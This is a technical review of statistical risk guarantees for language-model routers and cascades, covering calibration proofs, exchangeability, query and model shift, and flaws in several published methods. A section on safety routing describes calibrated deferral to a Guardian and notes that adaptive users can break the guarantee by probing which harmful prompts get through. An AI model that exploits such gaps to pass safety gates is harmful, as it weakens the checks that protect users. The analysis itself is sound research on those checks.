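# Whether finite-sample risk guarantees for model routers hold when the queries change

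## What a routing system is and what a risk guarantee promises

A model router is a rule that decides which of several language models answers each query sent to an AI service. With two models, the router chooses between a cheap model and a strong model that costs more to run. Many queries are easy, so operators use routers to avoid paying for the strong model when the cheap one is good enough. However, the router may send the cheap model a query that it answers incorrectly and that the strong model would have answered correctly.

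Several recent routers come with a statistical guarantee that failures on later queries will stay below a level the operator chose in advance. The designer tunes the router on a finite set of queries with known outcomes, then proves the guarantee by assuming that later queries come from the same source. This assumption often fails in real traffic, because customers start asking about new things and suppliers replace the models behind the router. How much of the guarantee still holds then depends on its exact terms.

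### Routers and cascades

In *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin and Bauer (2026) built a simple router. Their cheap model is Mixtral-8x7B, at about $0.0013 per query, and their strong model is a version of GPT-4, at about $0.0319, or 24.5 times as much. Both models are old by now, but the mechanism works for any pair. An embedding model turns the text of a query x into a list of 768 numbers. A logistic regression then turns the list into a score s(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that Mixtral can safely handle the query. If the score is at least a threshold t, the query goes to Mixtral. Otherwise, it goes to GPT-4. Lowering t raises the routing rate, the share of queries that go to the cheap model.

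A cascade is a router that tries models in order. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that returns the first model's answer if its confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the query to the next model. Unlike Uddin and Bauer's router, a cascade can therefore use the cheap first model's answer when deciding whether to call another model, but the operator pays for every model that runs.

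Microsoft sells a router as part of Foundry, its platform for hosted models. In the default "Balanced" mode, the router considers every model within a small quality range of the best one for the prompt (for example, 1% to 2%) and picks the most cost-effective. "Cost" mode widens the range to perhaps 5% or 6%, and "Quality" mode ignores cost. Microsoft recommends the router for mixed workloads, where simple prompts can go to faster and cheaper models, and recommends deploying a model directly where every request needs the same one. The catalogue page, Microsoft's *model-router*, lists 43 models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-6 Astra. The quality ranges are rules for choosing a model, not limits on failure proved from calibration data, so an operator who wants such a limit has to establish it separately.

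### Counting failures

A loss is a number that measures how badly the system handled one query. For routers, it is usually 1 if the router sent the query to the cheap model and that model failed, and 0 otherwise. Risk is the average loss over the queries that might arrive.

Papers differ on what counts as a failure. Uddin and Bauer count a failure only when Mixtral is wrong and GPT-4 is right, since routing loses nothing when both would be wrong. Sun and colleagues count every wrong answer that the cascade accepts. An operator who worries about wrong answers reaching users needs the stricter count, because a router can meet Uddin and Bauer's limit and still deliver many wrong answers to queries that neither model would get right.

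To choose the threshold, the designer needs a calibration set of labelled queries that were not used in training. Uddin and Bauer set aside 15% of each of two benchmarks, or roughly 1,100 questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 2,100 from MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). The operator sets the risk limit, α. The calibration procedure then searches for a threshold that sends many queries to the cheap model while keeping the estimated risk, plus an allowance for sampling error, within α.

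Risk can be measured over all queries or only over those a model accepts. In an example from Sun and colleagues, one stage of a cascade accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets 2 of them wrong. The risk is 2% over all 100 queries and 20% over the 10 accepted. If that stage is a cheap model, the 2% is the whole-traffic risk, the probability that an incoming query goes to the cheap model and fails there. The 20% is the routed risk, the failure rate among queries that went to the cheap model.

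Whole-traffic risk equals the routing rate times routed risk, so a router can have lower routed risk on one dataset but lower whole-traffic risk on another. On GSM8K, Uddin and Bauer's router sent 36.7% of test queries to Mixtral and 28.0% of those failed, so about 10.3% of all queries were routed and failed. On MMLU, it sent 90.3% and 19.1% of those failed, or about 17.2% of all queries. The router therefore had lower routed risk on MMLU but lower whole-traffic risk on GSM8K.

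A router can also meet a limit on whole-traffic risk with a very inaccurate cheap model, if it sends little traffic there. With α at 2%, it could send 2 queries in 100 to the cheap model and comply even if that model answered both wrongly. A limit on routed risk rules this out, but it is harder to work with because moving the threshold also changes the denominator, which is the number of queries sent to the cheap model.

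### Two forms of promise

The calibration queries are a random sample, so the threshold computed from them is random too. Here t̂ is the threshold that calibration produces, L(t̂) is the loss on the next query, and R(t̂) is the true risk at that threshold. A guarantee has to account for this randomness, and routing papers do so in two ways.

One is a limit on expected risk:

E[L(t̂)] ≤ α

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Conformal Risk Control* for losses that are bounded and never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The average E is taken over both the calibration data and the new query, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. So if many operators each drew their own calibration set and then served one more query, the average loss across all operators would be at most α. Sun and colleagues' guarantee has this form.

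The other is a limit that holds with high probability:

P(R(t̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the failure probability, the allowed chance that calibration yields a threshold whose true risk exceeds α. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) defined this form of guarantee in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* and suggested 10% as a representative δ. Uddin and Bauer use it with δ = 0.10, and their R is the routed risk. At that δ, at least nine calibration sets in ten yield a threshold whose true risk is at most α.

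A guarantee on expected risk limits only the average across calibrations, so individual calibrations can often exceed the limit. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in medical images so that it would miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels on average. They repeated this on 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean miss rate was 9.87%, within the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits came out above 10%. Part of that spread is noise from the 781 evaluation images, but the guarantee would allow the same spread even if none of it were noise.

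Neither promise implies the other. Suppose the true risk is zero after eight calibration draws in ten and 20% after the other two. The average risk is 4%, which satisfies an expected-risk limit of α = 5%, but the chance of exceeding 5% is one in five, twice what δ = 0.10 permits. Conversely, a high-probability promise does not limit how large the risk can be in the tenth of draws where it may exceed α, so the average can also exceed α.

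The high-probability form better suits an operator who calibrates once and then serves traffic for months. That operator relies on a single threshold, and if the calibration sample was unlucky, the excess risk lasts until someone recalibrates.

The guarantee reduces the share of queries that can go to the cheaper model. On GSM8K, with α at 30%, Uddin and Bauer compared their method with the usual practice of choosing the lowest threshold that meets the limit on held-out data, with no allowance for sampling error. The usual threshold sent 59.6% of queries to Mixtral, but its routed risk was 31.7%, above the limit. The calibrated threshold kept routed risk to 28.0% but sent only 36.7% of queries to Mixtral, which reduced the saving relative to using GPT-4 for every query from 58% to 35%. These figures come from a single split of the data, so they cannot confirm that the method would meet the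 limit in nine draws out of ten.

### What "distribution-free" covers

"Finite-sample" means that the inequality holds for the number of calibration queries available, not only in the limit of an infinite sample. A small calibration set makes the threshold more cautious, but the guarantee still holds.

"Distribution-free" means that the proof assumes nothing about the shape of the query distribution. The proof also assumes nothing about the quality of the score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that a bad score makes the result less useful but leaves this kind of guarantee valid. A router whose score is pure noise would typically send nothing to the cheap model, unless that model is good enough to take every query.

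A "distribution-free" guarantee holds for any distribution, as long as the calibration data and the test data share it. Bates and colleagues state this condition explicitly, though they allow the model's training data to come from elsewhere. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) states its result for any score and any distribution, provided that the calibration data are exchangeable with the test point. *RACER* (2026), another calibrated router, also limits its guarantee to unseen data from the same distribution. A guarantee calibrated on school mathematics questions therefore applies to new questions from that distribution, but not to questions about contract law.

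### How queries and models change

Exchangeability is the formal version of "the same source". *NL2RCtrl* (2026), a paper on controllers built from written requirements, gives the usual definition, that the joint distribution of the calibration observations and the new one stays the same under any permutation of their indices. In other words, if the labelled queries and the new one were shuffled together, nothing about them would show which one was new. Independent draws from one fixed distribution always have this property. A help desk's queries from March also have it if the operator shuffles them, labels 500 at random for calibration and routes the rest. The property probably fails if the operator calibrates on March's queries and routes April's after a product launch.

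It can fail in two ways that call for different remedies. Under covariate shift, the mix of queries, P(x), changes, but the chance of failure on any given query, P(failure | x), does not. For example, a homework service might receive mostly arithmetic in September and mostly proofs in May. The cheap model is as good at each question as before, but it now receives more of the questions that it gets wrong. Uddin and Bauer warn that some MMLU sub-topics may have failure rates above α even while the overall limit holds. If traffic shifts towards such sub-topics, the routed risk can rise even though neither model has changed.

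Under concept shift, P(failure | x), the chance of failure on a given query, changes. A model update is enough to cause this. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that an update to Microsoft's router that summer added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to the pool and removed four older models. Customers on the default settings received the change with no redeployment and no new version number. Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted by InfoQ, notes that a new model in the pool can change refusal behaviour and failure patterns without changing the format of the responses. An operator who had calibrated a failure limit on the old pool would hold labels that describe models no longer in use. Customers who choose a fixed subset of models do not receive new ones until they add them.

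An operator can detect a change in the mix of queries from the queries alone, but can detect a change in the chance of failure only from outcomes that someone has labeled. Both changes can happen at the same time.

### When a failure is a safety violation

So far, a failure has meant a wrong answer to a test question. The same methods can also decide when a system should defer to a more careful one. Safety routing is already in commercial use. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a narrow set of higher-risk requests to two of the company's strongest models is either blocked or sent to a less capable model.

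Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, put a calibrated threshold on such a decision. Their system has a Primary model, which pursues the main goal, such as low cost or helpfulness, and a more conservative Guardian, which may be a model or a person. The Primary scores each possible answer. If the highest-scoring answer leads every alternative by a wide enough margin, the system returns it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the answers that scored close to the top. Calibration sets the required margin so that the expected risk satisfies E[L] ≤ α under exchangeability. Here L measures how much worse the available answers are than the best answer overall, by the Guardian's standard.

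When the goal is to reduce cost, this is an ordinary cascade. Overman and Bayati paired GPT-4.1 nano with the full GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. The small model alone was right 55.9% of the time and the large one 83.3%. With α = 0.10, which allows an expected drop of at most ten percentage points from the large model's accuracy, the combination reached 76.6% at about two thirds of the large model's cost.

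For safety, they used PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts with two replies each. Annotators had marked the more helpful reply and graded the severity of any safety violation from 0 to 3. They kept the 3,552 prompts on which helpfulness and safety favored different replies. The Primary was GPT-4.1, instructed to judge helpfulness and ignore safety. The Guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity grade. The table gives averages over 30 random splits. "Excess severity" is how much higher the chosen reply's severity grade was than the safer reply's.

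| Policy | Excess severity | Chose the more helpful reply | Guardian decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% |
| α = 0.40 | 0.379 | 39.3% | 51.8% |
| α = 0.30 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| α = 0.10 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 0.000 | 15.6% | 100% |

The averages stay within the limit at every α that Overman and Bayati tried. At α = 0.40 the standard deviation across splits was 0.064, so some splits very likely exceeded 0.40, which is allowed under a guarantee on expected risk. Average severity also differs from the number of violations, since an average of 0.30 could mean that 30 replies in 100 are one grade worse or that 10 are three grades worse.

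The Guardian in this test uses human severity labels, so by construction it never errs. A real Guardian would sometimes fail to recognise harmful replies and let them through, but the guarantee would still formally hold because the loss is measured by the Guardian's own judgement. Exchangeability is also harder to justify here than for school mathematics, because people who want harmful answers choose their next prompt after seeing which earlier ones got through.

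## How calibration produces the guarantee

Both kinds of guarantee start from the number of calibration queries that would have gone to the cheap model at a given threshold and failed there. For a guarantee on expected risk, adding one imaginary failure to that number is enough. A guarantee that holds with high probability needs a larger allowance, calculated from the binomial distribution.

### Limiting expected risk

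Calibration uses n queries. For query i, let L_i(t) be 1 if the query scores at least t and the cheap model fails on it, and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, requires this loss to have an upper bound, which here is 1. The loss must also never rise as t increases, which holds because raising t only takes queries away from the cheap model. Finally, some setting must keep the loss within α for certain, and sending every query to the strong model does that.

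Let R̂(t) be the average of L_i(t) over the n calibration queries. From a finite list of thresholds fixed in advance, the designer picks the lowest one, t̂, that satisfies

(n/(n+1)) · R̂(t) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

If no value of t satisfies the inequality, every query goes to the strong model. Since R̂(t) is the number of failures divided by n, the left-hand side equals (failures + 1)/(n + 1). The rule therefore counts the next query, whose outcome is still unknown, as a failure.

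With n = 999 and α = 0.05, the condition becomes (failures + 1)/1000 ≤ 0.05, so at most 49 calibration queries may go to the cheap model and fail. If a threshold of 0.62 gives 49 failures and 0.61 gives 50, the router uses 0.62. The added 1 makes the limit slightly stricter than 5%, since 49 out of 999 is 4.9%. This effect is larger for smaller sets, and a set of 99 queries permits only 4 failures, or 4.0%. With fewer than 19 queries, no threshold meets the condition even if the cheap model never fails.

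The proof compares t̂ with a threshold that nobody could compute in practice. Suppose someone already knew the outcome of the next query, and let t′ be the lowest threshold on the list at which the average loss over all n + 1 queries is at most α. The new query's loss is at most 1, so the left-hand side of the rule is never smaller than this average. Any threshold that passes the rule therefore also keeps the average over n + 1 queries within α, which means that t̂ is at least as strict as t′. A stricter threshold never raises the loss, so

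L_{n+1}(t̂) ≤ L_{n+1}(t′)

It remains to limit the expected loss at t′. Let U be the collection of all n + 1 loss functions, with no record of which one belongs to the new query. Shuffling the queries does not change their average, so U alone determines t′. Exchangeability enters the proof in one line:

E[L_{n+1}(t′) | U] = (1/(n+1)) · (L_1(t′) + … + L_{n+1}(t′)) ≤ α

The equality holds because, under exchangeability, the new query is equally likely to be any member of the collection, so its expected loss is the unweighted average of the losses in the collection. The inequality follows from the definition of t′. Averaging over all possible collections gives E[L(t̂)] ≤ α.

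If the new query comes from a source with more hard questions, it is more likely than the others to be a failure, and the equality no longer holds. The rest of the proof doesn't depend on where the queries come from, so weighted versions of the rule change only this average.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also proved that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n+1) when the draws are independent and the loss has zero probability of jumping at any setting fixed in advance. With 999 calibration queries and α at 5%, the expected loss therefore lies between 4.8% and 5%. The method uses nearly all of the permitted risk, so even a mild rise in the failure rate takes the expected risk above α. The exception is a cheap model that is good enough to take all the traffic, whose risk can be far below α.

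The guarantee requires that the loss never rise as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its upper bound, whatever α is. The condition rules out some losses an operator might want, such as one that counts every wrong final answer, whichever model gave it. On some queries the cheap model is right and the strong model is wrong, so raising the threshold turns those successes into failures. A general repair is to replace each loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. This does not help here, because a query the strong model gets wrong would then count as a failure at every threshold.

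The method does not cover routed risk either, because routed risk is a ratio of two averages and can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. This happens if the queries moved off the cheap model are mostly ones it would have answered correctly.

### RACER and sets of models

*RACER* applies conformal risk control to a router that can send one query to several models and combine their answers. A base router first predicts how well each model m would do on query x. RACER converts each prediction into a score s(x, m) for which lower is better (in one version, one minus the predicted performance) and selects every model whose score is at most λ. Raising λ adds models, so a higher λ is more conservative and more expensive.

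On some queries, every model in the pool fails. To handle these, RACER adds a null model, an imaginary member of the pool that counts as correct exactly when all the real models are wrong. Its predicted performance is one minus the highest predicted performance of any real model. If the selected set contains no real model, the system declines to answer.

The loss is 1 if the set contains no correct model, and 0 otherwise. For calibration query i, let s_i be the lowest score among the models that answer it correctly. The loss is 1 exactly when s_i is above λ, so it is at most 1 and never increases as λ increases. Calibration therefore amounts to sorting the values s_i. With 999 calibration queries and α = 0.05, λ̂ is the 50th largest value, so at most 49 values are above it.

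RACER's Theorem 4.3 states that the expected loss on a new query is at most α if the calibration data and the new query are exchangeable. Theorem 4.5 adds a lower bound of α − 2/(n+1) if the draws are independent and the scores have no ties. Both proofs closely follow those of Angelopoulos and colleagues.

Neither theorem limits how often the final answer is wrong. The system takes a majority or weighted vote among the selected models, so several wrong models can outvote a correct one. If the set contains the null model and some real models, and all the real models are wrong, the loss is zero because the null model counts as "correct". The system still gives a wrong answer in this case, because it abstains only when the set contains no real models.

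The tests used three base routers and a pool of seven open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MMLU, CMMLU (a Chinese benchmark with 67 subjects) and ARC-Challenge (science questions that require reasoning). At α = 10%, the measured risk over 100 random trials clustered closely around 10% in every setting. This agrees with the two theorems, although many individual trials slightly exceeded the limit.

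RACER also improved accuracy, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the base router. The best single model averaged 57.1% over the four benchmarks. RouterDC, the strongest base router, averaged 60.9% alone and 62.1% with RACER. MLPR had the largest average gain, from 57.0% to 60.6%. However, MLPR alone exactly matched the accuracy of one model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, on all four benchmarks, so it had apparently sent every query to that model.

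In these accuracy tests, the experimenters tuned α for the highest validation accuracy, often choosing a value between 1% and 3% on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. An operator would instead fix α as a limit on risk. Compared with querying all seven models every time, RACER made up to 58.6% fewer model calls and was up to 4.5 points more accurate, presumably because leaving out weak models improves the vote. The ICML 2026 version of *RACER* adds coding tasks.

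### Limiting risk with high probability

Suppose one threshold is fixed in advance, m calibration queries score above it, and the true routed risk at this threshold is v. If the queries are independent draws, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability, the number of failures among those m queries follows a binomial distribution with m trials and failure probability v.

Learn then Test, a framework from 2022 that Uddin and Bauer mention as a stricter alternative to their own search, treats calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the risk exceeds α, and the designer may use the threshold only after rejecting it. If k of the m routed queries failed, the p-value is

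p = P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ k)

The p-value p is the chance of seeing at most the observed number of failures if the true risk were exactly α. If the true risk were higher, so few failures would be even less likely. A threshold passes when p ≤ δ, so one with risk above α has at most a δ chance of passing.

With 500 routed calibration queries, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, a true risk of 5% would produce 25 failures on average. At that risk, the probability of 18 or fewer failures is 8.6% and the probability of 19 or fewer is 12.7%, so the threshold passes with at most 18 failures. The measured rate must therefore be 3.6% or lower to support a claim of 5%. The rule for expected risk permits 24 failures in a calibration set of 500, but that set would include all queries, not only the routed ones.

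The Clopper-Pearson bound expresses the same test as an upper limit on the true risk. It is the highest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have probability δ, and it has a closed form:

UCB(k, m) = B⁻¹(1 − δ; k + 1, m − k)

Here B⁻¹ is the quantile function of the beta distribution. With 18 failures in 500 the bound is about 4.9%, and with 19 it is about 5.1%. The bound is at most α exactly when p is at most δ, so a designer can compute either one. At these settings, a threshold needs at least 45 routed queries to pass. With 44, a cheap model whose true risk is 5% would have a more than 10% chance of having no failures.

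So far the threshold has been fixed before calibration, but in practice the designer wants to try many thresholds and use the most economical one that passes. Each test could pass an unsafe threshold by luck, and the chance that at least one does can grow with the number of tests.

Fixed-sequence testing does not need a correction for the number of thresholds tested. Before looking at the calibration data, the designer lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest. The designer then tests them in that order, each at level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. The router uses the last threshold that passed. It can end up with a threshold whose true risk exceeds α only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which has probability at most δ, however long the list is. This argument does not require the risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises.

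For routed risk, the list cannot start at the strictest threshold, because too few calibration queries would score above it and the search would stop immediately. A designer can use the training data to choose a starting threshold that is likely to route comfortably more than 45 calibration queries. Whole-traffic risk avoids this problem because its denominator is always the full calibration set.

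### The gate of Uddin and Bauer

Uddin and Bauer call their logistic regression a gate. As a formula, the label that it learns to predict is

Y = 1 − 1[cheap model wrong] · 1[strong model right]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true, so Y = 0 marks a failure. By this label, Mixtral is safe on 64.6% of GSM8K questions and 78.4% of MMLU questions. Sending it everything would give routed risks of 35.4% and 21.6%, against limits of 30% and 20%. The gate therefore only has to remove a modest excess on either benchmark.

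Whether any gate can meet the limit depends on the share of safe queries, π. Suppose the gate routes a fraction a of the safe queries and a fraction b of the unsafe ones. Routed risk is then (1−π)b / ((1−π)b + πa), and it stays within α exactly when

a/b ≥ C, where C = (1−π)(1−α)/(πα)

For Mixtral, C is 1.10 on MMLU and 1.28 on GSM8K, so on GSM8K the gate has to route safe queries at no less than 1.28 times the rate of unsafe ones. Uddin and Bauer computed C for ten possible cheap models. For Claude 2 on GSM8K it is 0.17, which even a random gate satisfies. For Code Llama 34B on MMLU it is 10.92, which they consider too high for a gate this simple to achieve. C depends on π, so it also changes when the mix of queries changes.

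On MMLU, the guarantee reduced the saving relative to GPT-4 only from 90% to 87%. The usual threshold, tuned with no allowance for sampling error, sent 92.6% of queries to Mixtral at a routed risk of 19.6%, and the calibrated threshold sent slightly fewer.

On GSM8K the calibrated router was much more expensive, but the tuned threshold exceeded the risk limit by 1.7 percentage points, which Uddin and Bauer treat as their main result. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tuned threshold routed about 670 test queries. The standard error of its measured risk is therefore about 1.8 points, and the excess could easily be noise. For α from 5% to 50%, the calibrated router's risk stayed near or below the limit on both benchmarks, but all of these results used the same single split of the data.

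### Choosing the lowest threshold that passes

Uddin and Bauer compute the Clopper-Pearson bound at every calibration score and use the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α. They state that P(routed risk > α) ≤ δ then follows from the Clopper-Pearson property. That property covers a single threshold fixed in advance, but they choose theirs by searching over the calibration scores.

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, the paper that introduced the gate, argues that its search needs no correction for multiple tests because it is a case of fixed-sequence testing. But fixed-sequence testing stops at the first threshold that fails, while the paper's algorithm starts at the lowest threshold and moves up until one passes. Each failure therefore gives the search another chance to accept an unsafe threshold, and the unsafe thresholds are usually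 the low ones that it tries first.

Uddin and Bauer add that the measured risk fell or stayed the same at more than 99% of the steps up to the chosen threshold. This does not close the gap either. If risk never rises as the threshold gets stricter, every threshold above a safe one is also safe, but an unsafe threshold can still pass by luck.

The stated bound can fail even when risk is monotone. For example, suppose the score carries no information and the cheap model fails on 5.1% of queries at every threshold. The risk is constant, so it never rises, but with α = 5% every threshold is unsafe. A valid procedure with δ = 10% may therefore accept a threshold in at most 10% of calibrations.

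The search tries every calibration score as a threshold, so it tests groups that include the 45 highest-scoring queries and the 77 highest-scoring queries. The group of 45 passes only if it has no failures, which has a probability of 9.5%. The group of 77 passes if it has at most one failure, which has a probability of 9.1%. The probability that at least one of these two groups passes is 13.8%, which is above δ. With a calibration set of 1,100 queries, the search also tests about a thousand other group sizes, and none of them can lower this probability.

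The excess should be smaller when the score separates safe from unsafe queries well, because then only a few thresholds have a risk just above α and a realistic chance of passing. On GSM8K, the gate's AUC, the probability that it scores a random safe query above a random unsafe one, was only 0.578, where chance is 0.5. A score that weak leaves many thresholds with similar risks. It is hard to say whether the real failure probability exceeded 10%, or by how much, without many repeated splits.

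A designer could easily repair this by searching downward through the thresholds and stopping at the first one that does not pass, a method Uddin and Bauer mention. Another option is to fix the candidate thresholds in advance and divide δ by the number tested. Either method would probably route fewer queries to the cheap model, so the reported savings may be somewhat too high for a router with a proven limit.

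### A linear constraint for routed risk

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *A Linear Expectation Constraint for Selective Prediction and Routing with False-Discovery Control*, tried to limit routed risk without the large allowance of the binomial test. Their method, LEC, lets a system accept a model's answer if the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. Let S be 1 if the system accepts the answer, and let Z be 1 if it accepts the answer and the answer is wrong. The error rate among accepted answers is E[Z]/E[S]. Keeping this ratio within α is the same as requiring

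E[Z − αS] ≤ 0

which is an ordinary average and no longer a ratio. Each accepted wrong answer adds 1 − α to the total, and each accepted right answer subtracts α. The calibration rule asks for the total over the calibration set to be at most −1 and then chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies this. With 500 accepted answers and α = 0.05, it permits 24 errors, compared with 18 under the Clopper-Pearson test.

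With two models, the system accepts the first model's answer if that model is certain enough, otherwise tries the second, and abstains if neither is certain enough. LEC calibrates both thresholds together. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, with α at 5%, the system accepted answers to 20.3% of questions using Qwen2.5-3B alone, 33.4% using LLaMA-3.1-8B alone, and 33.9% using Qwen first and LLaMA second. The smaller Qwen model added little coverage here, but it answered about half of the accepted questions at lower cost.

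Averaged over 500 random splits, the error rate among accepted answers stayed within the limit in the tests that Wang and colleagues report. The thresholds were also less cautious than those from a Clopper-Pearson baseline. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-14B and α at 5%, LEC accepted 71.9% of the model's correct answers and the baseline 62.4%. (That baseline takes the loosest threshold that passes, so it has the same problem as the gate's search.)

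Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, under exchangeability, the probability of an error given that the system accepts the answer is at most α. The proof does not work as written. It replaces the expectation of Z − αS for the new query with the average over all n + 1 queries at the calibrated threshold t̂. In conformal risk control, that step is valid for t′, which depends symmetrically on all n + 1 queries, but t̂ depends only on the n calibration queries. Angelopoulos and colleagues used monotonicity to get from t̂ to t′. Their argument does not apply here because Z − αS can rise or fall as the threshold loosens.

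The theorem is also false in general. Suppose again that the score carries no information, that the model errs on 6% of queries, and that α is 5%. If the 20 calibration answers with the lowest uncertainty are all correct, their total is exactly −1 and a threshold passes. This happens in 29% of calibrations, and in others a larger group may pass. Because the score doesn't predict errors, the error rate given acceptance is 6% for answers the system later accepts, whatever the threshold, which exceeds α.

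The same example shows that no calibration rule can guarantee this conditional rate for every distribution unless it never accepts anything. The conditional probability excludes calibrations in which the system accepts nothing, so they cannot offset the unlucky ones. A high-probability guarantee avoids this problem because it allows a fraction δ of calibrations to fail.

The flaw probably had little effect in the experiments, because the uncertainty scores were informative and the calibration sets for the two text benchmarks had about 4,000 and 5,000 questions, so a single query could hardly move the threshold. With a weak score or a small calibration set, LEC's limit is better treated as a target that the method usually comes close to, rather than a guarantee.

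### What the methods guarantee

Other routing methods described as "conformal" guarantee different quantities. Su, Lin and colleagues proposed CP-Router, which chooses between an ordinary language model and a slower reasoning model on multiple-choice questions. It builds a prediction set of answer options that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α, and treats a large set as a sign of uncertainty. This construction is conformal risk control with a loss of 1 whenever the set omits the right answer. The guarantee applies to the set and does not limit how often the chosen model answers wrongly.

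C3PO (Valkanas et al., 2025) limits the probability that a cascade's cost exceeds a budget. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) contrasts this with its own guarantee that, for K models, the prediction set of the model where the cascade stops contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − Kα. With three models and α at 5%, that probability is at least 85%. C3PO is easier to set up because it calibrates without human labels, but its guarantee does not cover the quality of the answers.

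According to Sun and colleagues, Conformal Risk-Controlled Routing, by Xue and colleagues (2025), calibrates a routing loss for a whole system made up of a small model and a candidate set of larger ones. Sun and colleagues object that a limit on the whole system's loss does not show how much each stage contributes to the errors the system accepts.

Uddin and Bauer present their gate as the only one of these methods that decides from the query alone, and they group RACER with the methods that need model outputs. That seems wrong, because RACER's base routers predict each model's performance from the query text before any model in the pool runs. The gate does differ from RACER in targeting routed risk and in the form of its guarantee.

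| Method | What it limits | Form of the guarantee | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | Chance that the model set has no correct member | Expected loss ≤ α | The vote can still produce a wrong answer |
| CP-Router | Chance that the prediction set omits the right answer | Coverage ≥ 1 − α over all queries | How often the chosen model is wrong |
| C3PO | Chance that cost exceeds the budget | P(cost > budget) ≤ α | Quality of the answers |
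| LEC | Error rate among accepted answers | Stated as ≤ α on average over calibrations | The limit can fail when the score is uninformative |
| Conformal Risk-Controlled Routing | Routing loss of the whole system | Risk control by conformal calibration | Each stage's share of the errors |
| Uddin and Bauer's gate | Routed risk, counting only failures that the strong model would have avoided | Stated as P(routed risk > α) ≤ δ | Queries that both models get wrong; the search for the lowest passing threshold |

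## The assumptions behind the guarantee

A router can exceed its risk limit even when the queries have not changed, because the guarantee also assumes that the models stay fixed, the labels record the right kind of failure, and the calibration procedure matches the proof. Some proofs require a monotone loss, which never rises as the threshold becomes stricter.

### Exchangeable queries

Changes in traffic over time can break exchangeability, and so can the way an operator collects labels. If staff label only the queries that customers complained about, the calibration set contains too many failures and the threshold is stricter than necessary. If they label only queries whose answers are easy to check, the set probably contains too few failures and the threshold is too loose.

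Queries also arrive in groups. Suppose an operator labels 1,000 queries from 50 conversations, 20 from each. Questions in one conversation share a topic, so if the cheap model fails on one, it is more likely to fail on the rest. If failures within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 queries estimate the failure rate only about as precisely as 208 independent queries would. A binomial test that treats them as 1,000 independent draws greatly underestimates the sampling error.

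Labelling one query per conversation avoids the problem. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) takes this approach with mathematics problems. It groups them into families and adds one answer from each labelled family to the calibration set.

Risk can stay within the limit even without exchangeability. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, calibrated language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. When the answers in the test set came from different chatbots than those in the calibration set, at least 90% of runs still met the target for agreement with people. The proof did not cover this case, so an operator could not have relied on that result in advance.

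### Frozen models, prompts and settings

Calibration labels record how particular models failed under particular prompts and settings. The models' outputs may be random, as long as they come from the same random process before and after deployment. Chen and Li's theorem requires the operator to fix the model, its sampling settings, the uncertainty score and the answer checker without looking at the calibration data.

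Moving a model to different serving software could also change its behavior. Chen and Li reran their trained models on different software in 32 comparisons of 50 problems each. In one comparison, the share of wrong answers fell by 2 to 16 percentage points (a 95% interval). But only seven of the 96 such intervals they computed excluded zero, and about five would do so by chance, so this is weak evidence that the software made a difference.

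*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that deliberately changes its models. Its four tiers range from a small fine-tuned classifier to GPT-4-Turbo. In each round, the system groups the queries that cheaper tiers passed upward. The strongest model generates training examples for the most important groups, and the system fine-tunes the cheaper models on them. It then retrains the router and recalibrates the thresholds. Over three rounds, the share of queries handled by the two cheapest tiers rose from 68% to 81%, and the cost fell from 20.3% to 15.9% of the cost of using only the strongest model.

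Recalibration restores the guarantee only if the calibration queries were not used in the retraining, because a fine-tuned model will probably do better on queries it has already seen.

Each recalibration also adds another chance of drawing an unlucky sample. With δ = 10%, the chance that at least one of twelve independent monthly recalibrations produces an unsafe threshold could reach 72%. An operator who wants a 10% limit for the whole year could divide δ by twelve, which would make each month's threshold more cautious.

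### Labels that measure the right failure

The guarantee limits only failures as the labels define them. For generated text, Guo and colleagues label an answer as good enough if an automatic similarity score reaches a set level. They report that these labels agree with human judgment in 84–87% of cases. The remaining 13–16% is about three times their 5% limit on failures, so the limit may be a poor guide to the failures a customer would notice.

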